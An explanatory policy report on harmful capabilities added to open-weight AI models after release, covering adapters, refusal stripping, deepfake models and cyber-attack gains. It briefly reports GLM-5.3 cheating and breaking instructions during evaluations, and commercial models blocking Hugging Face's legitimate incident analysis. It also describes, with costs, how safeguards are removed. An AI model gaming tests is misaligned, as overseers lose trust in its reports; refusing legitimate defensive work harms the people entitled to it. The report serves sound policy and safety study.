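# Regulating harmful capabilities added to open-weight models after release

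## What changes when someone modifies a released model on their own computer?

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the file, so anyone can download it, run the model on their own computer and change it. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and many versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. People often loosely call them "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, points out that most of their developers withhold the training data and code.

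Regulating open-weight models is difficult because people may use a different version from the one the developer tested. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on data they choose and share the result. Many such changes are useful, but some give the model a harmful capability that it lacked at release, or unlock one that its developer had tried to block. The risk is greater when the original model is more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

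### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year. People were downloading that model over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If testers had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it. A company that runs its own service can also filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but a person with a local copy can leave the filter out.

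The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists halting downloads among the measures that can slow a model's spread. Removing the easy download link stops many casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy that someone else kept. Copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries share.

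Developers and governments accept this loss of control because open weights have many benefits. Some research into how models work internally requires access to the weights, and few universities could afford to train a large model from scratch. A hospital or law firm can run a model in-house without sending records to an outside company, and no provider can alter or withdraw that model. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their language when its developer never would have. Open release also helps competition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face before late 2022, and have since lost much of that share to independent developers, online communities and Chinese companies.

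Defenders of computer networks also have reasons to run open-weight models on their own machines. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, it first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and none of the attacker's data left the company. Any rule on harmful modification has to allow this kind of work.

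### How people change a model

The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a smaller set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who fine-tunes an image model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The expensive part, the original training on a vast body of data, is already done. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) pointed out early that this creates a policy problem, because publishing the weights lets other people add capabilities without paying for the original training.

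Fine-tuning need not change every weight. The most popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small supplement. If one layer of a model holds a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 16.8 million, LoRA trains two much smaller tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then runs with W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many as W. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Chan and colleagues report that LoRA cut the number of weights to be trained by a factor of roughly 10,000, with little apparent loss in performance.

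Such a supplement is called an adapter. It does nothing on its own, but it changes the model's behaviour when a user loads the two together. This makes regulation awkward because the person who adds a capability can share a small file that contains no working model, while the unaltered model is hosted on a different page or website.

People also merge models that others have fine-tuned separately from the same base model. Chan and colleagues describe research in which merging a model tuned for a language with one tuned for a task produced a model that could do the task in that language, without any training on the two together. Finally, many users compress a model so that it fits on an ordinary computer. This lets more people use the model's existing abilities, though it is not meant to add new ones.

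### Removing a refusal, adding an ability, connecting a tool

These techniques serve very different ends, and the differences matter for what a developer could have known before release.

Most developers train their language models to refuse certain requests. This training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so someone who removes the refusals gets answers that the released model could already have produced. The result, a safeguard-stripped model, is more dangerous because it answers requests it would previously have refused, but strictly speaking it is no more capable.

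Users can also add knowledge, a skill or a person's likeness that the weights lacked by training the model on new material. A general image model cannot draw most private individuals because it was not trained on pictures of them. Once a user fine-tunes it on photographs of one of them, it can place that person in any scene the user describes. Text models can gain abilities in the same way, and Casper and colleagues cite variants that people have tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

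A user can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by connecting it to tools such as a search engine, a private library of documents, or a program that lets it run code and act on the results over many steps. Chan and colleagues point to research in which such additions raised capability considerably while using little computing power compared with the original training. Tools can also undo some of the developer's precautions. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a model can still use dangerous material that the developer kept out of its training data if a user supplies that material through a document search.

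It is not always clear whether a change removes a safeguard or adds a capability. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, but Tse and colleagues report that current methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than erase it, so a little further training can bring it back. Whether that training restores an old ability or adds a new one depends partly on how those terms are defined.

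Policy documents often ignore the distinction between unlocking an ability a model already had and adding a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both tuning a model for harmful purposes and undoing its safety training as ways to misuse open weights. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, by any method. This approach has some merit. Whether the ability was dormant or new makes no difference to the victim of a fraud or a fake image. A single round of fine-tuning can both undo safety training and add abilities, and an official who tests the finished model sees only what it will now do.

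Before release, a developer can remove the refusals from its own model and test what the model can do without them, but it cannot examine the photographs, data sets or tools that other people will add later.

### Six moments in the life of a modified image model

A hypothetical case shows who could step in, and when. A company publishes an image model. A man in another country downloads it, trains an adapter on photographs of a former colleague so that the model can produce sexual images of her, and puts the adapter online.

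Before releasing a model, the developer can still filter the training images, test the model, give selected users access first (a staged release) or keep the weights to itself. If the law gives it the power, a regulator can ask the developer, an identifiable company, for tests and documents. The website that will host the file (the hosting platform) can set conditions for accepting it.

At the download stage, the hosting platform could require users to identify themselves or apply for access, and the developer or the platform could withdraw the file. Withdrawal has had mixed results. In August 2024 the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had called that version the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024).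 But Longpre and colleagues' ranking of the ten most downloaded models that appeared on the site between that month and August 2025 includes two named stable-diffusion-v1-5 and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive. The names suggest that other people had put old copies back, although the ranking alone does not prove this.

The man modifies the model on his own computer at home. He needs no account or permission, and nothing alerts the developer or the hosting platform when he starts. Police could act if making such a tool is a crime where he lives, but something else would first have to lead them to his computer. If he had rented a machine from a cloud company, that company could also intervene.

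The modification becomes visible to others when its maker shares the adapter. The hosting platform can then refuse or delete it, a regulator that supervises platforms can press for its removal, and police can pursue the uploader if distribution is an offence. But other users may already have copies. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a hosting platform popular with makers of image models, announced a ban on models of real people. Users organised to save the banned models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a rival site, two months later.

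People mostly use the adapter on their own computers, where its use is as hidden as its making. But if somebody builds a paid website or an app around the modified model, there is an operator for a regulator or the police to find.

The colleague may learn about the images only when they appear on a social network. The network can take them down, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have a procedure for handling reports of such content. Police can look for the person who posted them. It is harder to trace an image to the adapter and then to the man who made it, because a user who runs a model locally can omit or remove any label identifying the image as AI-made.

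### Who makes the changes, and who benefits from them

The man in this example has some technical skill. Most people who would use his adapter have less, and the framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai published in 2026, sorts potential misusers by what they can do:

| Kind of actor | What they can do with an open-weight model |
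|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software and rely on bypasses that others have published; they do not change weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine, with publicly available tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain a whole model, build agents around it and tune the complete system |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's |

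Tse and colleagues emphasize how these groups interact more than any single group. They describe a professional team or a well-resourced actor doing the difficult work once and publishing the result, which ordinary users then download. All four groups can get a published file at the same time, whereas a closed service can turn some customers away.

The evidence suggests that the person modifying a model is often less capable than a professional team. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original safeguard-stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They came from at least 1,055 producers, 61 per cent of whom had published just one. Other accounts compressed and repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, so deleting an original no longer removed the model. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

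Those figures are for models with refusals removed, but models with added abilities spread in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict identifiable people. Together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times, an average of more than 400 downloads per variant. Once a skilled developer shares a variant, ordinary users can use it without training a model themselves, so the number of people able to cause the harm no longer depends on how many could have built the tool.

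Size still offers some protection. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware even to run, let alone fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect most of their misuse to come from well-resourced actors. Smaller models don't have this barrier. Of the entries that 10a Labs collected, 41 per cent had between three and eight billion weights, which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

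## How much harmful capability can a modification add, and at what cost?

### Adding a person's likeness to an image model

The harm is best documented for images. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online, found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse. Its analysts also found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Anyone who downloads such a model can make new images of a child who has already suffered abuse.

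The number of videos does not show how many came from modified models, because a video rarely carries a reliable trace of the software used to make it. Casper and colleagues offer partial evidence. Citing the IWF and others, they report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. The page of 128 victims is more direct evidence, since its links led to the modified models themselves.

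For adults, the main evidence comes from Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford, who counted the almost 35,000 deepfake variants described earlier. Of these, 96 per cent targeted women, and many had descriptions or tags that suggested sexual use. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Most of the variants were adapters, and the team estimated that making one requires at least about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming computers have. The download total may overstate harm, because one person may download many variants and never use most of them, but a survey of public websites also misses every adapter that its maker kept private.

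Adding a likeness takes so little training because the base model can already draw bodies, clothes, rooms and light, and the adapter only has to supply one face. If the developer kept sexual images out of the training data, a user may need a second adapter to generate them, but image software can load several adapters at once. Two people who have never been in contact can therefore each publish part of a harmful capability, and a third can combine the parts.

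### Training a language model to attack software

Language models offer a rare comparison in which the original training stayed the same and only the later training changed. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the two share a base model, meaning the product of the first and most expensive round of training, and "every gain comes from post-training". The card lists these results on three tests of hacking ability:

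| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Turning flaws into working attacks (869 tasks) | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | The same tasks with more time | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real flaws, with credit for partial progress (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |

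The further training made a large difference to exploiting flaws but only a modest one to finding them. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym problems as its predecessor, but still only 15 per cent of the total. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, by the security company Semgrep, reports a slight decline in flaw-finding on the company's own test, from an F1 score of 26.8 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 23.8 per cent for GLM-5.3. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real flaws it catches. Both models missed more than four-fifths of the flaws.

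Developers' own scores need some caution, as do scores from any test on which a model can cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also break its instructions in separate evaluations. Z.ai had taken precautions against this in its own tests by giving the model no web tools and limiting which sites it could reach.

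Outside testers have since confirmed most of the jump. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. According to the summary in Vonk (2026), *Open weights, no brakes*, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2 per cent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 per cent). The difference is too small to rank the two models with any confidence. Both rates are far below the 54.4 per cent on Z.ai's model card because Anthropic counted only finished attacks and scored each attempt separately.

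On a second Anthropic test, with 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had judged those two models roughly equal in hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Even a 4 per cent success rate can be useful to an attacker, who can run the model repeatedly until an attack works.

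In a more realistic test at Anthropic, one researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and gave the model less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack with 20 minutes of human help and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

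All this capability came from further training, but a well-resourced developer did that training, with engineers who had built the base model. Z.ai let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Each such task needs working software, a flaw and an automatic way to check whether the attack succeeded, and the model has to attempt a great many of them. Z.ai's model card does not give the cost of this work. A hobbyist could have downloaded GLM-5.2 in June, but would not have had a comparable stock of practice tasks or a cluster of machines to run them on.

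The comparison therefore shows how much attacking skill someone can add to an existing base model, but not what it would cost an outsider to do so. Even the people doing the training may misjudge the result, since Z.ai writes in the card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this stage. An outsider no longer needs to repeat the work, because Z.ai published the finished weights after a two-week delay.

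### Unlocking what a model already knows

GLM-5.3 refuses when a user openly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues got past those refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests with what they call simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk reports that giving the model a false reason for the request worked least often, in 64 per cent of tests. A method that requires control over how the model runs worked in 92 per cent of trials, and editing the weights worked in all 50 trials. Anthropic's customers cannot use the last two methods on Claude, because the company keeps the weights and controls the interface.

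Editing the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 per cent, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that a team that already knew the procedure would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the model's release.

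Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, because it sells a competing product and does not release its own weights. He adds that Z.ai says it spent the two-week delay on safety checks and hardening. Both companies may be right, since the refusals Z.ai strengthened in those weeks could still have been easy to remove.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capability available to malicious actors. It is harder to establish whether actual attacks have increased. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), a 30 October post in the newsletter Interconnects, revisits an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier. Lambert had written that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert had also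 argued that even a leak of Mythos itself in April would have led to more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. In Lambert's view, people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction that looked likely to fail.

Then, in October, a wave of critical vulnerabilities emerged in widely used software, along with reports of major hacks. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. One of Lambert's reasons was that an attack takes several steps. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to put such a site online and draw victims to it.

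Lambert's observation is good evidence against the most dramatic forecast, that open weights at this level would quickly cripple public infrastructure. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because victims may take months to notice an intrusion and companies often keep quiet about one. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no provider holds a log that could connect the model to the break-in. One sign of such use came in August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, when Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

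The October wave does not settle the matter in the other direction either. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and disclosed flaws are often already being repaired. Measuring GLM-5.3's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other models and tools already allowed, would require knowing which attacks would have failed without it, and nobody knows that yet. A month is also a short time to judge a model that people can keep indefinitely, though it will become less useful to attackers as software makers repair the flaws it can find.

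### How the danger grows with the size of the model

GLM-5.3 is only one model, and unlocking may matter more for some models than for others. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the safeguards from two families of open-weight language models and comparing each model before and after. The families were Meta's Llama 3, with versions from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

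An ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test and point out that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They used a substitute with two parts. The first is accuracy, A, the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. The second is compliance, C, the share of openly harmful requests that it goes along with. For this they generated 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks, and had another model judge whether each reply complied. They multiply the two to get an estimate of effective dangerous capability:

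E = A × C

The safety gap is E for the stripped model minus E for the original. Suppose a hypothetical large model answers 80 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly but complies with only 5 per cent of harmful requests, so E is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Stripping it lowers accuracy to 78 per cent and raises compliance to 95 per cent, which makes E about 0.74 and the gap 0.70. For a small model with the same compliance rates, but accuracy that falls from 35 to 34 per cent, E would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.32, a gap of about 0.3.

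The real models followed this pattern, and the gap widened as they grew larger. The Llama models were modified by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before the change, a large model and a small one can look similarly safe because both refuse, but the large one is capable of more harm once it stops refusing.

The estimate is rough. A model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing on four-option questions. Choosing the right option also doesn't show that a model can guide someone through practical laboratory work. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than any single value, and it agrees with Anthropic's finding that stripping GLM-5.3 left its scientific knowledge intact.

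People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer dangerous requests. They included sets of 50 and 1,000 safe examples so that developers can check for this effect. A business that adapts a model for its customers and then shares it may therefore publish a model with weaker safeguards without knowing it.

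### What fits on a home computer

Whether someone can make these changes in private depends largely on memory. To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights should fit in the memory of the graphics processors, and the space they take up is simple to work out:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers usually store each weight in two bytes. Compression can reduce this to one byte or half a byte, with some loss of quality. An early version of Stable Diffusion has about one billion weights in all, and the main network of FLUX.1, a newer image model, has about 12 billion. Z.ai lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion weights.

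| Model | Two bytes per weight | One byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Stable Diffusion (1 billion) | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Small language model (8 billion) | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| FLUX.1 (12 billion) | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB |
| GLM-5.3 (753 billion) | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |

A good gaming card has 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for any of the first three models in some form. GLM-5.3 needs much more. The Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centres, has 80 gigabytes, so the full-size weights need at least 19 of them, or three servers at the usual eight processors per server. The one-byte version needs ten processors, or two servers. These figures exclude the working memory a model needs while it runs, so the actual requirement is somewhat higher.

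Training a model takes more memory than running it. In a common set-up for full fine-tuning, the computer holds about 16 bytes for every weight: two for the weight itself, two for its next correction, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and running averages of past corrections. A model with one billion weights then needs about 16 gigabytes, which is still within reach of a gaming card. GLM-5.3 would need about 12,000 gigabytes, or 151 H100s. Adapters avoid most of this extra memory, because only the adapter's own weights need the additional bytes. A 24-gigabyte card was therefore enough for the deepfake adapters in the Oxford study. Even with an adapter, though, the whole of GLM-5.3 has to be in memory somewhere.

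Dombrowski and colleagues report that their toolkit can modify models of up to about 300 billion weights on one server with eight H100s. This limit is consistent with the server's memory, since 300 billion weights at two bytes each take up 600 of its 640 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Few people own three servers of this kind, but renting them is not especially expensive. Anthropic's figures for stripping GLM-5.3 work out to $2 per processor-hour. On 24 rented processors, 2,200 processor-hours would take just under four days, and 600 would take about one day. Renting would, however, leave a payment record with a cloud company.

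Smaller versions of large models narrow this difference. The blogger jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, estimates that hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000 can run GLM-5.3-Flash, the model that built the Chrome attack in Anthropic's test. A criminal group could afford that much more easily than a private person could. Regulators who relied on model size to keep dangerous modifications out of private homes would have to expect that protection to shrink as developers fit more ability into fewer weights.

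### What makes a modification expensive

Computing often costs less than obtaining the material needed to train the missing ability into the model. Some of that material is easy to get. Photographs of a person are free on social media, and 51 harmful questions with answers take little time to collect. Practice tasks for hacking are harder to obtain because skilled engineers have to build them. In biology or chemistry, much of the relevant material is specialised, and whoever collects it must be able to tell good information from bad.

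Knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training, so some developers now filter hazardous text out of the data before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested how well this filtering withstands attempts to put the knowledge back.

Researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text that could help with biological weapons. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token is a word or part of one). That made filtering more than ten times as effective as the defences that developers add after training, and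 the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than one per cent of the computing used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues. The filter was blunt, though, and also removed many harmless documents.

For a small model, the computing needed for an attack on that scale costs too little to deter anyone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so the longest attack needed roughly 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million calculations, or 1.2 × 10^19. One H100 running at a realistic 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in under nine hours, for about $17 at the rental price above. The obstacle to attacking a filtered model is finding hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text, whereas 51 examples were enough to strip a Llama model of its refusals.

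When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information along with the question, the filtered models could use it. A document search can therefore bypass the filter, as Tse and colleagues warned, and more thorough filtering cannot fix this. Filtering still helps to limit harm, because a user must first obtain the documents and recognise which ones matter, and a novice may be unable to do either.

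The evidence from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of data filtering proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they suspect that results depend heavily on how developers filter. From the studies so far, they conclude that removing a whole scientific field can protect a model durably, but removing narrow topics or examples of bad behaviour does not. A model can learn toxicity quickly even if it was never trained on toxic text. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, and it is unclear whether they will need stricter filters.

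Safeguards that developers add after training have a poor record of withstanding tampering. Some researchers have designed training methods to make models resist it, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo the current ones in minutes with a few dozen examples. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which small changes to the fine-tuning settings defeated protections that their designers had called tamper-resistant. Casper and colleagues expect no complete solution, because enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

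Developers can make some harmful capabilities harder to add than others. Filtering the training data cannot keep out a private person's face, since the user supplies the photographs. It works better for biological weapons, because the hazardous knowledge is specialised and a model can do most useful work without it. Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills, because much of the same material teaches a model to attack, write and repair software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. GLM-5.3 is a discouraging case, since Z.ai trained it to be better at both coding and security, and its largest security gains were in building attacks.

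## Can tests before release foresee what others will add?

A developer that cannot stop outsiders from adding a harmful capability can still try to estimate, before it publishes the weights, how dangerous a modified version could become. The usual safety test, which counts how many harmful requests the model refuses, does not attempt this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that such tests measure the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker will use a modified one.

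Three scores on the same test of a dangerous skill make the problem clearer. Let R be the score of the model as released, M its score after the tester has trained it for harm, and U the highest score that anyone could ever reach by modifying the weights. Nobody can measure U directly. But R cannot exceed U, because an attacker is free to use the model unchanged, and M cannot exceed it either, because an outsider with the same resources could repeat the tester's training:

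R ≤ U and M ≤ U

An ordinary test measures what a model can do as released, which may be far less than what others could get it to do by modifying it. In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer uses money and skill to bring the model as close to that upper limit as it can. Tse and colleagues describe such simulated attacks as giving a tighter upper bound on what others could extract from the weights, but that holds only if the tester tries at least as hard as every later attacker. Successful training proves that a capability can be added, while a failed attempt shows only that one team did not add it with its own data, methods and budget.

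### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They had in mind an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

They first trained the model further to stop it refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it in biology and hacking by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, they used sets of expert questions and let the model search the web. For hacking, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of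 text.

Much of the argument rested on a comparison with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's internal rules define a risk level called High, which in biology means that a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that the team could make was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High. But o3 may have been close to that level, because OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a month earlier. The team also tested three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

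In biology the training made a clear difference. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. Even after extra practice, the trained model scored below the experts' 54 per cent at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of the in-house tests and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run four more tests. On average the trained model matched o3 on these and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the missing refusals and to web browsing, so the training mainly got the model to give answers it already knew and helped it to look up the rest.

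The training barely improved the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, all the models, including o3, failed completely unless the testers gave them hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so the team could gain little by removing refusals. Many of the failures had little to do with security, such as when the model gave up too early or wasted time on slow commands.

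Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker somewhat. The team estimated that the model would solve three-quarters of the professional set if given 367 attempts at each challenge. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, without significantly advancing the state of the art. They write that the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI did not release the versions trained for harm.

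### How hard did the testers try?

The team acknowledged that its training data was fairly small and included no attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software, and that the tools around the model were simple. It also said it had not tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Doing so might have raised the scores further.

Z.ai's work a year later suggests that such limits can matter a great deal, at least in hacking. The further training that produced GLM-5.3 more than tripled the number of working attacks on one test. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and another agent check that each task was solvable and grade the attempts. OpenAI had 264 challenges, mostly written for student competitions. The two companies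 started from different models, so nobody knows how much the same training would have improved gpt-oss. Still, the flat result of 2025 is only weak evidence that later training cannot add much hacking ability.

A developer that tests its own model and wants to publish it has little reason to keep testing after a reassuring result. OpenAI reduced this problem by working with SecureBio and asking outside groups for comments, but its own staff did the malicious training and decided when to stop.

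### A baseline that moves

OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, because it would not be able to intervene once the weights were out. In the notation above:

marginal risk = U of the new model − U of the best model already available

There is a good argument for this measure. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, keeping another one private protects few people and denies researchers and businesses its benefits.

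In practice both terms are hard to estimate. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for harm, but not its rivals. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the estimate more cautious. If the team undertrained gpt-oss, that would understate its lead, and it is unclear which error is larger. The team acknowledges that the scores also leave out practical differences, such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune. A model that scores no higher than its rivals but runs on cheaper hardware gives the same ability to more people.

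A more serious difficulty is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose society can tolerate a score of 60 on some test, and the best open model scores 50. Three developers then publish models one after another, scoring 54, 58 and 62. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only four points, yet the third model scores above 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold.

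The steps can also be large. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists scores on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, of 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026), 32.2 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July) and 54.4 for GLM-5.3 (August). A developer that publishes a model scoring 55 per cent today could describe its marginal risk as negligible, although the same model would have more than doubled the best open score in June.

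### How a test ages

Even a thorough test can only use the methods that exist at the time. In September 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion weights. About four months later Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, each with worked reasoning from a newer Google model. They also found a simple way to make the model think for longer before it answered. The model then solved 17 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 8. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours, which would cost about $14 at the rental price that Anthropic's figures imply.

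Skill at competition mathematics is harmless, but the case shows a limit of testing before release. No tester could have run this experiment when Alibaba released the model, because the Google model that wrote the examples did not exist yet and nobody had published the method. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason during its original training and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. If they are right, U was already high in September 2024, but nobody knew how to reach it.

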